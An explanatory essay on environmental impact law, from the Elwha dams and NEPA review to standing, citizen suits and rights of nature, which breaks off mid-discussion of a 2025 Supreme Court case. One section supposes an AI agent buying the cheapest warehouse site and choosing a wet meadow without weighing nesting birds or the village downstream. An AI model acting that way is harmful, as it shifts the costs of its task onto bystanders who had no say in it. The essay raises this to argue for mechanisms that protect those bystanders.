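# Environmental impact law as a model for making powerful builders, including AI agents, weigh bystanders

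## What problem were these laws meant to solve, and what tools do they use?

Environmental impact law applies when someone wants to build a dam, road, mine or housing estate that will harm others. It governs builders, including companies, landowners and public agencies, for the sake of bystanders. Bystanders are the people, animals, species and habitats that a project affects and that have no part in deciding on it. The modern version began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1 January 1970, and most countries now have similar laws. Some of the rules only require the builder to study the harm beforehand. Others forbid the harm or let the builder make up for it somewhere else.

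Economists call the underlying problem an externality, a harm that a decision causes to someone other than the person deciding. A dam's owner pays for concrete, land and labour and so has good reason to use no more of them than necessary, but has no such reason to limit how many fish die below the dam, because their deaths cost the owner nothing.

### The dams on the Elwha

In 1910 Thomas Aldwell, a Canadian entrepreneur backed by Chicago investors, began building a hydroelectric dam on the Elwha, a salmon river in north-west Washington State. He had already bought the land along the river. The dam began operating in 1913, and a second, Glines Canyon Dam, followed eight miles upstream in 1927. According to the National Park Service's *History of the Elwha*, the power ran a pulp mill in Port Angeles and supported the region's growing logging industry.

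Neither dam had a fish ladder or any other way for fish to pass. Ten runs of sea-going fish had used the river, and the dams left them about five miles of it. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Frances Charles (2025) put the loss at 75 miles of river and stream, or 95% of the pristine salmon habitat. Charles chairs the council of the Lower Elwha Klallam Tribe, whose people had depended on those fish. The lower reservoir also flooded the tribe's ancestral village and the place where, in its tradition, the Creator bathed and blessed the Elwha people.

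The tribe could do little about it. In an 1855 treaty it had given up its land and kept its right to fish, but that right was worth little in 1910. The Lower Elwha Klallam Tribe's *Historical Village Sites* explains that tribal members were not US citizens until 1924, so they could not get title to their ancestral holdings or the fishing licence the state had begun to require. Kendall (2011), in *The Elwha Dams, Part 4*, a local newspaper history, adds that the state jailed several Klallams after the dam went up, and that in 1916 it barred Native Americans from fishing outside their reservations, when this tribe had none. "We had no power, no contact with Congress," Robert Elofson, the tribe's natural resources director, told Kendall.

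### Why ordinary law left them out

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that harm of this kind need not persist if the law is clear about who holds which right and the parties can bargain easily. Fishermen who value a river more than a mill owner values a dam can pay him not to build it, or, if they hold the right, he must buy them out to build it. The people with most to lose on the Elwha had little money to offer and a right that no official would honour, and the animals could not bargain.

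Property law favoured Aldwell, since he owned the banks, and at common law a wild fish belongs to nobody until somebody catches it. The remaining option was liability law, which lets an injured party sue for damages. A claimant needs a right that the court recognises, and must then prove the loss and its cause. The tribe had no such right in practice until 1974, when a federal judge, George Boldt, upheld the treaty and awarded the treaty tribes half the salmon harvest.

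The state of Washington at one point wanted to estimate legal damages, but it could not say how much had been lost to the dams because nobody had counted the fish before 1910. *Making the Case for Ecosystem Restoration by Dam Removal* (Winter and Crain, 2008) compares later estimates based on the available habitat, which for Chinook salmon ranged from 1,284 spawning adults to more than 17,000. To put a price on the loss, a court needs a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the dam, and a range that wide hardly provides one. Courts also award damages after the harm has occurred, when it may be too late to help the fish.

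One state rule, in force since 1890, was meant to protect the salmon by requiring a fish passage on any dam "wherever food fish are wont to ascend". Aldwell ignored it, according to the National Park Service's *Dam Construction*, and the state's fish commissioner, Leslie Darwin, then offered to waive it if Aldwell built a hatchery beside the dam. The hatchery opened in 1915. Its staff took more than 22 million eggs from fish caught at the foot of the dam, but within eight years so few fish were arriving that the state gave up on the hatchery. In the 1970s the state made a similar deal with a later owner, who paid for a channel for rearing young Chinook, and officials agreed that fish passage was unnecessary.

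A rule already covered the Elwha, but no one with an interest in the fish had the power to make the state apply it. The officials who did have that power twice traded enforcement away.

### The tools

Legislators have since tried several ways of making decisions account for the harms that builders had left out. The mildest is mandatory review. Before a public agency approves a project, it must carry out an environmental impact assessment, a study of the likely effects and the alternatives. NEPA regulates only the procedure, so an agency that has properly studied the harm may still go ahead. Its supporters hope that officials who have to describe the damage in public will choose differently, or that someone who reads the description will make them. When the Elwha dams finally came up for federal licensing, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission began such a study in 1989. Winter and Crain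 describe it as the commission's first to consider removing dams over their owner's objections, though it considered this only to a limited extent.

Outright prohibition is much stronger, at least on paper. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 bars federal agencies from carrying out, funding or licensing projects likely to jeopardise a listed species. It also forbids anyone, including private landowners, to "take" an endangered animal, which covers killing, harming, harassing and capturing it. To find out whether a project is barred, an agency consults the government's wildlife agencies about how the project would affect listed species, and they may reply with a jeopardy finding.

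In practice, a ban often becomes a set of conditions. Removing the Elwha dams was itself a federal project, and it released 21 million cubic yards of trapped sediment, enough to wipe out a whole generation of young fish. In July 2012, the fisheries agency concluded that the work would not jeopardize the listed fish. Charles testified that a key element of that finding was a requirement that the tribe and the state run their hatcheries as a "gene bank" for the native stock.

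Offsets allow a developer to cause damage in exchange for producing a gain elsewhere. For example, a company that drains a marsh pays to restore another one. The usual goal is no net loss, which means the gains at least equal the losses. For this to work, the gain must be additional, meaning it would not have happened anyway. Aldwell's hatchery was a crude early offset that hatched eggs below the dam to substitute for the spawning grounds above it.

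All of this depends on enforcement, and the agency in charge may want the project built. The last tool is therefore to give neighbours, tribes and conservation groups a right to comment, join the proceedings or go to court. The Lower Elwha Klallam intervened in the licensing of the lower dam in 1976, before the National Park Service and two state agencies did. The interventions turned the licence into a veto point, a stage at which someone other than the builder might stop the project, but they did not win the case by themselves. Winter and Crain thought the commission was unlikely ever to have ordered the owner to remove the dams, and much more likely to have "balanced" the interests so as to keep the dams profitable. In 1992 the parties negotiated a settlement, which Congress passed as a statute, and the dams came down between 2011 and 2014.

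### How the laws came about

The main American statutes arrived within four years of each other. The Clean Water Act of 1972 came after NEPA and requires builders to get a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers before filling in protected waters, including some wetlands. Those permits later became the main American testing ground for offsets. The Endangered Species Act followed in 1973. All three laws have changed since, most recently through the permitting act signed on 3 December 2026, as EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026) reported.

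Impact assessment spread widely, perhaps because it doesn't forbid anything. Canada and Australia adopted it in the early 1970s. The European Community made it compulsory for large projects in a 1985 directive, and the World Bank began requiring assessments from its borrowers a few years later. Governments endorsed it as a general principle at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit.

Europe's Habitats Directive, also of 1992, goes much further and combines several of the tools. If a project may significantly affect a protected site, the authorities must assess it, and they may approve it only once they are sure it will not damage the site's integrity. A narrow exception allows projects that have no alternative and serve an overriding public interest, but the state must then secure compensating habitat.

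These laws mostly apply to new decisions and tend not to cover what is already built. Elwha Dam was built before the federal licensing system began in 1920, and its owner did not apply for a licence until 1968, 55 years after the turbines started.

### The mitigation hierarchy

Most of these regimes also share a rule about the order in which builders should deal with harm, called the mitigation hierarchy. A builder should first avoid harm, for instance by choosing another site, then minimise any harm it cannot avoid, then repair the damage on site. Only the remaining harm may be offset. American regulators adopted a three-step version for wetland permits in 1990: avoid, minimise, compensate.

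Aldwell went straight to the last step, but the order matters because some steps are more certain to work than others. Leaving a marsh undrained keeps it in place, while a replacement marsh may fail, and the builder has usually finished the project before anyone can check. If builders can choose freely among the steps, most will take the cheapest, which is often an optimistic promise.

Reducing harm can also mean giving up some of what a project was built to produce. Biologists who tested the Elwha dams in the 1980s found that as few as 28% of Chinook fry survived the Glines Canyon turbine at full power. Nearly all young steelhead survived going over the spillway when enough water flowed over it, compared with 32% at low flow. But water that goes over the spillway generates no electricity. Pink and chum salmon stood to gain little from any fish passage because the reservoirs had covered much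 of their spawning ground.

Timing matters as much as cost, because builders can avoid harm only while their plans can still change. In the 1990s Tanzania used World Bank money to build a hydroelectric dam above the waterfalls of the Kihansi gorge. Early studies had found no major environmental problem. John Gerstle, the engineer who led the later impact assessment, told NS Energy that none of them had been a full assessment, and his own team started late. He said in Guernica's *Will protecting an endangered toad trump Tanzania's need for energy and development?* that they were working "literally one step ahead of the bulldozers". About a year into construction, biologists found a toad new to science that lived on two hectares of ground in the spray of the falls.

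By then only the later steps remained. The World Bank paid for sprinklers to imitate the spray. CPSG's *Kihansi Spray Toad*, an account by conservation planners, reports that nine months passed before they worked, and the spray zone dried out. The toad population recovered for about two years and then collapsed. Mongabay's *Kihansi spray toad goes extinct in the wild* (2009) gives both habitat loss and a fungal disease as causes, so an earlier start might not have saved it. The species survived because zoos in the United States had taken in some of the toads.

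Kihansi is also an argument against applying the hierarchy too rigidly. A consultant to the World Bank said in The World's *Endangered spray toads return to Tanzania* (2016) that the site could supply a third of the country's electricity, and only a tenth of Tanzanians had power at that time. Avoiding all harm to the toad might have meant giving up that electricity. Where the habitat is common and easy to recreate, insisting on avoidance may waste money. The hierarchy works best as a default that the builder needs evidence to depart from, and the evidence should be strongest where the loss would be permanent.

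### Why anyone compares this with AI

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions toward a goal with little step-by-step human direction. It works for whoever gave it the task, but a capable one may affect a great many other people and animals. Suppose a company asks an agent to find and buy the cheapest flat site for a warehouse. The agent might choose a wet meadow because it is cheap, and the task includes no instruction to consider the birds that nest there or the village downstream that the meadow protects from floods. Like Aldwell, the agent need not be malicious to cause harm. An agent differs from a property developer in its motives, speed and legal position, but both can make decisions without considering the bystanders they affect. Legislators have been trying to fix that problem for more than fifty years.

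### How to tell whether a mechanism worked

Two questions need separate answers. Did the mechanism change the builder's decision? And did the bystander end up better off?

The fish-passage law of 1890 neither changed what Aldwell built nor helped the salmon. The hatchery deal changed what he built but didn't help the salmon either. The licensing fight and the statute that ended it changed the decision completely, about eighty years late, and the results for the fish are good but incomplete. NOAA Fisheries' *Dam Removals on the Elwha River* reports that lamprey are increasing and that summer steelhead have reappeared, probably descended from trout stranded above the dams. Coho salmon recovered enough for the tribe to open a small ceremonial and subsistence fishery in 2023. In December 2025, though, Charles still placed Chinook and steelhead in the early to middle stages of recolonising the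 river, with commercial and sport fishing closed. Pailthorp (2026), in *Lower Elwha Klallam Tribe's reservation will nearly double in Land Back deal*, reported that the federal government is also returning to the tribe nearly 1,100 acres that the dam removal uncovered.

"Better off" has to mean better off than without the mechanism, not better off than before the project. A law that halves the damage from a road has helped the animals beside it, even though they are worse off than when there was no road. If a developer abandons a mine because the price of copper fell, the valley is spared, but not because of the law. The second question, whether bystanders are better off, is usually the harder one to answer. Anyone can read a permit and see what the builder changed, but finding out how a toad population is doing takes years of fieldwork, and a fungus may kill the toads before that work is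 finished.

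## Does making builders study and publish the harm change what they build?

Mandatory review protects bystanders only if studying a harm leads officials or builders to cause less of it. Critics say officials merely learn to describe the harm and then go ahead with the project.

### One ski resort, step by step

In 1978 a company called Methow Recreation asked the US Forest Service for a permit to run a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain above a sparsely populated valley in Washington State. The dispute over the permit ended in 1989 with the US Supreme Court's decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, which is still the leading judgment on what NEPA requires of an agency.

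A review begins with screening, when the agency decides whether NEPA applies and how much study the project needs. The act covers "major federal actions", which include private projects that need federal land, as Methow Recreation's did, or federal money or permission. It doesn't cover a landowner who clears a private wood without needing a federal permit.

If NEPA applies, there are three levels of study. A categorical exclusion covers a kind of action that the agency has already decided normally does no significant harm, such as routine maintenance, and needs very little paperwork. The Congressional Research Service stresses that an exclusion is a form of NEPA review, not an exemption from it. When the agency expects no significant harm but has no exclusion to use, or doesn't know how serious the harm would be, it writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study that ends in either a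 "finding of no significant impact" or a decision to study further. A project likely to do significant harm needs a full environmental impact statement.

Full statements are rare, though they get nearly all the attention. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a Government Accountability Office report, cites an estimate by the White House's Council on Environmental Quality that about 95% of reviews are exclusions, under 5% are assessments and under 1% are full statements. The office had to rely on an estimate because most agencies did not count their smaller reviews.

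The ski resort needed a full statement. The next step is scoping, when the agency asks other agencies, tribes and the public which effects and alternatives it should study. The Forest Service looked at wildlife, water, soil, air, traffic and the local economy, both on the mountain and in the valley below. How far to look is often the most important choice in a review. In 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway meant to carry crude oil. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo opposing the 2026 permitting act, Bookbinder (2026) writes that the court held that the study could leave out the drilling that would supply the railway and the refining at the other end. The agency no longer has to count the refinery's pollution, though people who live nearby may still breathe it.

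The agency then compares alternatives, including a "no action" alternative that serves as the baseline. The Forest Service compared five, ranging from no resort to one with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time. Even without a resort, it expected new houses, cars and wood stoves in the valley to push air quality below state standards unless somebody acted, and a resort would make the smoke worse.

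The Forest Service circulated a draft for comment in 1982 and released the final version in 1984, after Congress considered protecting the mountain as wilderness and decided against it. The document was almost 150 pages long, plus twelve appendices. (Congress has since capped most full statements at 150 pages.) During this stage an agency also consults the wildlife agencies if a listed species might be affected, answers the substantive comments, and then publishes its decision with reasons. In this case, the regional forester decided to issue the permit.

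### The right to choose the harm

The Forest Service knew roughly what harm to expect from the development it was permitting. It had examined 75 native species and expected 31 of them to decline within a decade of development. It also thought a pair of spotted owls and their young would probably be lost. The state's game department warned that the valley's migratory deer herd could shrink by more than half.

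The study was much less definite about remedies than about harms. The Forest Service suggested that the county set up an air quality authority, limit fireplaces and require new buildings to be weatherproofed. It called its proposals conceptual and said it would work out the details at the design stage. The Methow Valley Citizens Council, a local group, sued with other opponents, and a federal appeals court agreed with them. The court read NEPA as requiring the agency to reduce the harm and explain exactly how, and also to analyse the worst case where it lacked the data for a reasoned forecast.

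The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An agency must take a "hard look" at the consequences and discuss possible remedies in reasonable detail, but it doesn't have to adopt any of them. The court wrote that NEPA prevents "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The justices also rejected the worst-case requirement, partly because it could give highly speculative harms too much weight.

Much of the harm would occur off the mountain, on land that only the state and county could regulate, and the court thought it would be odd to stop the Forest Service from acting until those governments had decided what to do. That is reasonable up to a point, but it left the bystanders, here the deer, depending on a county that had no duty under NEPA to help them, after a federal decision that would bring the houses and traffic.

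Nobody ever built the resort. Its backers had years of trouble over money, water and local opposition, and it is hard to say how much of that trouble the study caused.

Congress has now written the court's view into the statute. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the text that the 2026 permitting act's sponsors took to the Senate, describes the product of a NEPA review as "an informational document" and adds that nothing in NEPA mandates a particular outcome.

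### The end of the common rulebook

NEPA is short, and for most of its history, regulations set out the detailed steps. In 1977 President Carter ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to write those regulations and told other agencies to obey them. The council issued them in 1978. President Trump revoked Carter's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the council concluded that without the order it probably had no power to bind other agencies. It withdrew the regulations through an interim rule that it issued in February and that took effect in April. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed the withdrawal.

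The council received about 108,000 submissions in its own public consultation, and classed some 90,000 as campaign form letters and 457 as unique comments. It then adopted the rule without changing a word. It had defined the issue as whether it had legal authority, so evidence that the regulations were useful could hardly affect its decision.

Agencies must still review projects after the withdrawal, because the duty to write a statement, the three levels of review and the study of alternatives are all in the statute. Congress moved several of these there in 2023. But agencies no longer share a common procedure. By early July 2025 the departments of Defense, Energy, Interior, Agriculture and Transportation, among others, had published their own procedures, which the law firm Pillsbury now describes as the main working framework. For example, the old regulations had guaranteed the public at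 least 45 days to comment on a draft statement, and several agencies made that comment period optional. The 2026 act puts public comment into NEPA itself, according to *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), an explainer from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supported the bill.

Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, although the act's changes to NEPA applied from the day of signing. Geman's *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (2026) reports new limits on the scope and length of reviews.

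Many of the changes affect screening. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a summary of the bill as introduced, says an agency could combine two or more exclusions to cover one project, or skip its own study where a state or tribal review does the same job. The bill also lengthened the list of what does not count as a major federal action. A later ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment* indicates that this list covers Department of Transportation-funded projects with a federal share below $10 million. Bookbinder expects fewer projects to be reviewed overall, which seems right. How much bystanders lose as a result depends on whether the reviews were helping them.

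### Why a study might change a project

Studying harm in advance can change what builders build if they would otherwise cause it unknowingly. At the Kihansi dam in Tanzania, a proper survey before construction might have found a rare toad while the plans could still change. But builders and regulators sometimes go ahead even when they know about the harm. At Sandy Butte, the Forest Service listed the losses a proposed ski resort would cause and issued the permit anyway.

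In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, the political scientist Serge Taylor attributed NEPA's influence on projects to the specialists it made agencies hire. The law requires agencies to draw on several disciplines, so those staffed mostly by foresters and engineers had to bring in biologists and other environmental specialists, who could object to a route in planning meetings before anyone had become attached to it. Taylor thought their influence depended on outside pressure. Engineers may overrule a biologist who argues only that a marsh matters, but it is harder to ignore one who can add that opponents will attack the agency's analysis in court. Those opponents also needed the specialists, since much of their evidence came from that analysis.

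Publicity may also work more directly, by embarrassing an agency or giving its opponents time. Bookbinder argues that NEPA gave environmental groups time to organise and educate the public, and that faster reviews will give them less. If review works this way, it favours bystanders that people care about, such as the Methow deer, whose numbers mattered to hunters, over those that may have no one to defend them, such as an obscure snail.

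The remaining theory is that agencies reduce a project's harm to avoid the burden of a full review. Suppose a highway agency plans a road across a marsh and would have to write a full impact statement. If it moves the road or puts it on a bridge, the expected harm may fall below the "significant" threshold. The agency can then stop at the shorter environmental assessment and publish a "mitigated finding of no significant impact." The law professor Bradley Karkkainen, in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002), thought this might be one of the act's most valuable effects. In the 1990s federal agencies produced roughly 50,000 assessments a year and only about 500 full statements, counting drafts and supplements, so they could have been doing this often.

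Karkkainen also criticized the arrangement. The builder got a shorter review as soon as it made its promises, and agencies seldom went back to check whether the bridge had been built as promised or the marsh had survived.

This theory implies that reforms that make review easier could hurt bystanders. The highway agency moves the road because the full statement is slow and expensive. If Congress makes the full statement quick, or lets the project through on an exclusion, the agency has less reason to move the road. A wider exclusion wouldn't hurt bystanders if it added only projects that really are harmless. But if it also covered projects that builders used to redesign, it could hurt bystanders a good deal, and a count of impact statements wouldn't show the harm.

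### Forecasts checked against outcomes

All of these theories depend on the forecasts being roughly right, some more than others. A few researchers have checked forecasts against the results of completed projects.

In the United States, Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher compared 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements with what had happened on the ground, for *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987). Fewer than a third of the outcomes were clearly close to the forecast. Few forecasts were plainly wrong either, but many were too vague to be wrong. For example, a statement that deer numbers "may decline" is consistent with any outcome.

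Ronald Bisset had found the same problem in Britain. His *Post-development Audits to Investigate the Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions* (1984) examined 791 predictions from the assessments of four large projects. He could test only 77 of them, and judged 57 of those probably accurate. He could not test the other 714, either because of how the assessors had worded them or because nobody had collected the data.

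Ralf Buckley's *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (1991) audited only numerical, testable predictions from across the country. Their accuracy averaged 44%, where 100% means an exact forecast. Predictions were less accurate when the actual impact was worse than predicted (33% on average) than when it was as predicted or milder (53%). Buckley could include only the small minority of projects with usable monitoring data. Builders who monitor carefully may well forecast carefully too, so the typical Australian prediction of that period could have been less accurate than these averages.

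These audits are more than thirty years old, and modelling of noise, air pollution and water flow has improved since. Wildlife forecasts may not have improved as much, because they depend on how animals respond to disturbance and on what else happens to them in the meantime.

An inaccurate forecast can still be good enough to rank options. On Sandy Butte, the Forest Service needed to know only that a bigger resort would probably kill more deer, not exactly how many. A mitigated finding needs a much more precise forecast, because the agency must judge that the harm will fall below a threshold once the builder has kept its promises. Yet that judgment rests on the shorter kind of study, and Karkkainen complained that agencies rarely checked it afterwards.

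### What happened to the decisions

Most research on whether reviews change decisions comes from Europe, and the effects it has found are modest. Christopher Wood and Carys Jones used documents and interviews to study 40 British planning applications for *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions* (1997). They found that officials used the assessments and often thought them helpful, but the assessments seldom changed the outcome.

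Matthew Cashmore and colleagues reached a similar view in their review of the wider literature, *The Interminable Issue of Effectiveness* (2004). They concluded that assessment played a limited part in decisions on design and consent, mainly because it was poorly connected to the process it was meant to inform. They also thought that its slower effects, such as what developers and officials learn from doing many assessments, deserved more attention from researchers. In *Environmental Impact Assessment* (2007), Stephen Jay and colleagues also found only a moderate influence on decisions, and projects were adjusted much more often than refused.

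Environmental reviews rarely end in refusal. Alberto Fonseca and Robert Gibson even titled their 2021 study of Brazilian and Canadian review reports *Why Are Projects Rarely Rejected in Environmental Impact Assessments?* Refusals are easy to count, but a low number doesn't show whether officials approve almost everything or builders know what would fail and don't propose it.

The other methods also have weaknesses. Interviews rely on people who took part, and an official who spent two years on an assessment probably wants to believe it mattered. A planner might instead credit their own judgment for an idea that came from the assessment. Most importantly, these studies lack a comparison group. Ideally, researchers would compare similar projects with and without a review, but governments require reviews for the projects they expect to do more damage.

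Newer work has not filled the gap. In *Evaluating EIA Systems' Effectiveness* (2018), John Loomis and Maurício Dziedzic found that researchers had mostly studied whether agencies followed the procedure, and much less often whether the environment gained. Joule Post cites recent American studies from Resources for the Future and the Breakthrough Institute as the research behind the 2026 act, but these measure lawsuits and delay. Those are real drawbacks, but legislators have no comparable figure for benefits such as preserved marshes and owl habitat to weigh against them.

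Review rarely seems to stop a project, but it fairly often leads to small changes. Those changes can matter a lot to particular animals. If a builder moves a road 200 metres to avoid a breeding pond, the frogs keep their pond, but a table of decisions would show the same approval as if the road had not moved.

### Changes that leave no record

The main reason for caution about all these findings, including the discouraging ones, is that a builder may change the plan before filing it. For example, a developer's consultant might notice a wetland on a map and advise leaving it alone. The developer redraws the layout, and the wetland never appears in the application as something at risk. A researcher who later compares the draft assessment with the approved project will find no change, and may conclude that the review did nothing.

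In *EIA Screening in Denmark* (2005), the Danish researchers Eskild Holm Nielsen, Per Christensen and Lone Kørnøv found that developers altered many projects while officials were still deciding whether to require an assessment, often after informal talks about what would make one unnecessary. The incentive Karkkainen described therefore operates in Denmark too, which suggests that studies of the formal assessment alone miss part of the effect.

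Asking builders what they would have built without the required study doesn't help much. A company that wants a permit has a reason to claim that it gave up a more profitable design, and it can file an inflated first plan just to scale it back later. An honest company may not know the answer, because NEPA, a wetland permit, a worried insurer and the price of drainage pipe might all have influenced the same redrawn layout.

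Researchers could instead look for projects that cluster just below the size at which a government requires an assessment. England, for instance, generally screens housing schemes of more than 150 homes, so an unusually large number of schemes with 149 would show that builders respond to the rule. It would not show that they do less harm, because a builder can stay below the threshold either by dropping the houses nearest a wood or by splitting one estate into two applications.

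The withdrawal of the American regulations may offer a better test. The Forest Service, in the Department of Agriculture, and the Bureau of Land Management, in the Department of the Interior, manage similar land, often side by side. Since July 2025 they have followed separate procedures, with no common regulations. If one agency exempts from study a kind of project that the other still studies, researchers could compare what gets built on either side of the boundary. Researchers have until about June 2027, when both agencies must have new procedures in place. They would need to see the builders' early sketches as well as the applications.

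## Who can enforce the rules for those who cannot sue?

A court hears a case only if someone with "standing" brings it, which means someone with a personal stake of a kind the court recognises. Local residents could sue the Forest Service over the ski resort in the Methow valley because its smoke and traffic would reach their homes. The valley's deer also had a stake in whether the resort was built, but animals have no standing in most countries.

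### Should trees have standing?

In 1969 the Forest Service approved a plan by Walt Disney's company for a $35 million ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, sued to stop it. The club wanted the courts to accept it as a spokesman for the valley, so it chose not to claim that the resort would hurt its members. An appeals court refused to accept the club in that role.

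Christopher Stone, a law professor, thought the valley itself was the party that stood to be harmed. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), he proposed giving legal rights to forests, rivers and other natural objects. He rushed the article into a law journal issue that he knew Justice William Douglas would read while the Supreme Court was considering the case.

To Stone, something had legal rights if someone could sue in its name, the court would count its own injury, and the remedy would go to it. A river polluted by a mill met none of these conditions. A downstream landowner had to bring the case, the court counted only the landowner's losses, and the landowner could take the money and leave the river polluted. Stone wanted courts to appoint guardians for rivers, as they do for adults who can't manage their own affairs. A guardian could inspect the river, sue the mill and spend the damages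 on cleanup.

A guardian for a river has to know what is good for it. Stone argued that this is possible because lawyers already speak for infants and corporations, and because it is easier to tell when a lawn needs water than what a large institution wants. This argument is weaker when one part of nature gains at another's expense. Removing the Elwha dams put a whole generation of young fish at risk for the sake of later ones, and a guardian for the river might have disagreed with a guardian for that year's salmon.

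The Supreme Court ruled against the Sierra Club by four votes to three in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972). The majority accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife could count as an injury, but required the plaintiff to be among the injured. Justice Douglas dissented, citing Stone, and would have let the Mineral King valley sue in its own name. The majority's rule was easy to meet, and the club went back to the lower court with members who hiked in the valley. Disney never built the resort, and Congress added the valley to Sequoia National Park in 1978.

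### The elephants and the plane tickets

Meanwhile, from 1970, Congress put "citizen suit" clauses into most of the big environmental statutes. Under the one in the Endangered Species Act, any person who gives 60 days' written notice can sue a builder or an agency for breaking the act. The judge may award legal costs, so a small group with a good case can afford a lawyer.

The Supreme Court limited these clauses in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Interior Department had decided that agencies did not have to consult the wildlife agencies about projects abroad. American money was supporting projects in Egypt and Sri Lanka that might harm crocodiles, elephants and leopards. Two members of Defenders of Wildlife had visited the areas and hoped to return. The court held that hoping to go back "some day" was not an injury, and that Congress could not give everyone a right to sue simply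 to see the law obeyed. Justice Harry Blackmun argued in dissent that the two women could have met the majority's injury requirement just by buying plane tickets.

Eight years later the court let people sue a company for polluting a river in South Carolina because they were reasonably afraid to swim there, although the trial judge had found no proof of harm to the river. So an American case can go ahead without any harm to the bystander, and can fail even when elephants are in danger, because the court looks at whether the human plaintiff has been harmed. This favours animals that live near hikers and birdwatchers. In 2004 a federal appeals court considered a suit brought in the name of the world's whales and dolphins over the US Navy's sonar. It thought Congress could let animals sue, but found that Congress had not done so.

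### A forest with rights

Some countries have gone further towards Stone's proposal. A 2017 New Zealand statute made the Whanganui river a legal person with two guardians, one chosen by the government and the other by the river's Māori tribes. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature as a whole and lets anyone ask the authorities to enforce them, even someone with no plans to visit the place at risk.

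Los Cedros is a cloud forest reserve in north-west Ecuador, home to the critically endangered brown-headed spider monkey. In 2017 the environment ministry allowed a state mining company and its Canadian partner to begin exploring for metals there. The nearby municipality of Cotacachi sued, and in November 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled that the permission violated the rights of nature. The court banned mining in the reserve and ordered the companies to remove anything they had built and replant. It reasoned that where a project might drive species to extinction, the state must not allow it while the science is uncertain. In the Methow case, by contrast, the US Supreme Court did not require the Forest Service even to describe the worst case.

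Los Cedros shows that rights for nature can help stop a mine, though the court also relied on human rights to water and consultation. Biologists had also worked in the reserve for decades and could tell the judges what lived there. Ecuadorian courts had earlier refused to stop Mirador, a large copper mine in the Amazon region, when opponents made a similar argument.

### Do outsiders defend the right animals?

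Anyone who speaks for an animal may be pursuing some other goal. American developers often suspect that conservation groups look for a rare species wherever they want to block a project. The Endangered Species Act would allow this, because anyone can petition the government to list a species and sue if it doesn't respond in time.

Berry Brosi, a biologist, and Eric Biber, a law professor, tested the developers' suspicion in *Citizen Involvement in the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2012). They compared two groups among 913 American species listed since 1986: those that citizens had petitioned or sued over, and those that the Fish and Wildlife Service had chosen itself. The developers were partly right, because the citizens' species were more likely to conflict with development, but those species were also under greater threat on average.

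The threat scores came from the agency, which had no reason to favor its critics. The study included only listed species, so it doesn't show how many weak petitions failed. Still, it is good evidence that outsiders found seriously threatened animals that officials had been slow to protect, perhaps because protecting them would have led to conflict with builders.

### How judges gave NEPA its force

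NEPA has no citizen suit clause. Ramachandran explains in *Ecology Law Quarterly* that challengers have to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general statute that lets people contest unlawful decisions by federal agencies. In 1970 it was unclear whether NEPA would have much force in court.

The Atomic Energy Commission's rules required licensing boards to ignore environmental harm unless an outside party raised it, even when the commission's own staff had written a study. Opponents of a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged the rules. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), Judge Skelly Wright of the federal appeals court in Washington held that the procedures in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) were strict duties that courts would enforce. Agencies had to consider their environmental studies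 when making decisions. The commission had to rewrite its rules and review its pending licences. The utility still finished the plant, and the first reactor started up in the mid-1970s.

The duty was hard to ignore because courts could cancel an agency's decision for breaching it. Hite (2025), in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, a report for Congress, describes this cancellation ("vacatur") as the "ordinary" remedy for a breach of the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts typically used it when an agency had skipped the review or made an error that cast serious doubt on the decision. In other cases they sent the study back and left the approval standing. Injunctions, which order a builder to stop work, were less common and harder to get.

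*Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, examined 387 cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them. Nonprofit groups brought 72% of the cases, and ten organisations brought about a third of those. Sanders (2026), in *How the Senate permitting bill would weaken courts*, lists data centres, pipelines and immigration detention centres as recent targets of such suits.

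Challengers' loss rate of four in five covers only appeals, so it does not show that four suits in five were groundless. It leaves out agencies that lost at trial and fixed the study, and disputes that settled. It also leaves out studies that officials wrote carefully because they expected a suit, which may be the largest group. John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020) that opponents took only about one NEPA decision in 450 to court. If lawsuits helped bystanders much, it must have been mainly because agencies wanted to avoid being sued.

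### The Supreme Court tells judges to defer

The Supreme Court weakened the threat of lawsuits in May 2025 with *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The federal railway regulator had approved the 88-mile oil railway out of Utah's Uinta Basin after a study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval because it found that the study covered too little about drilling and refining. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision.

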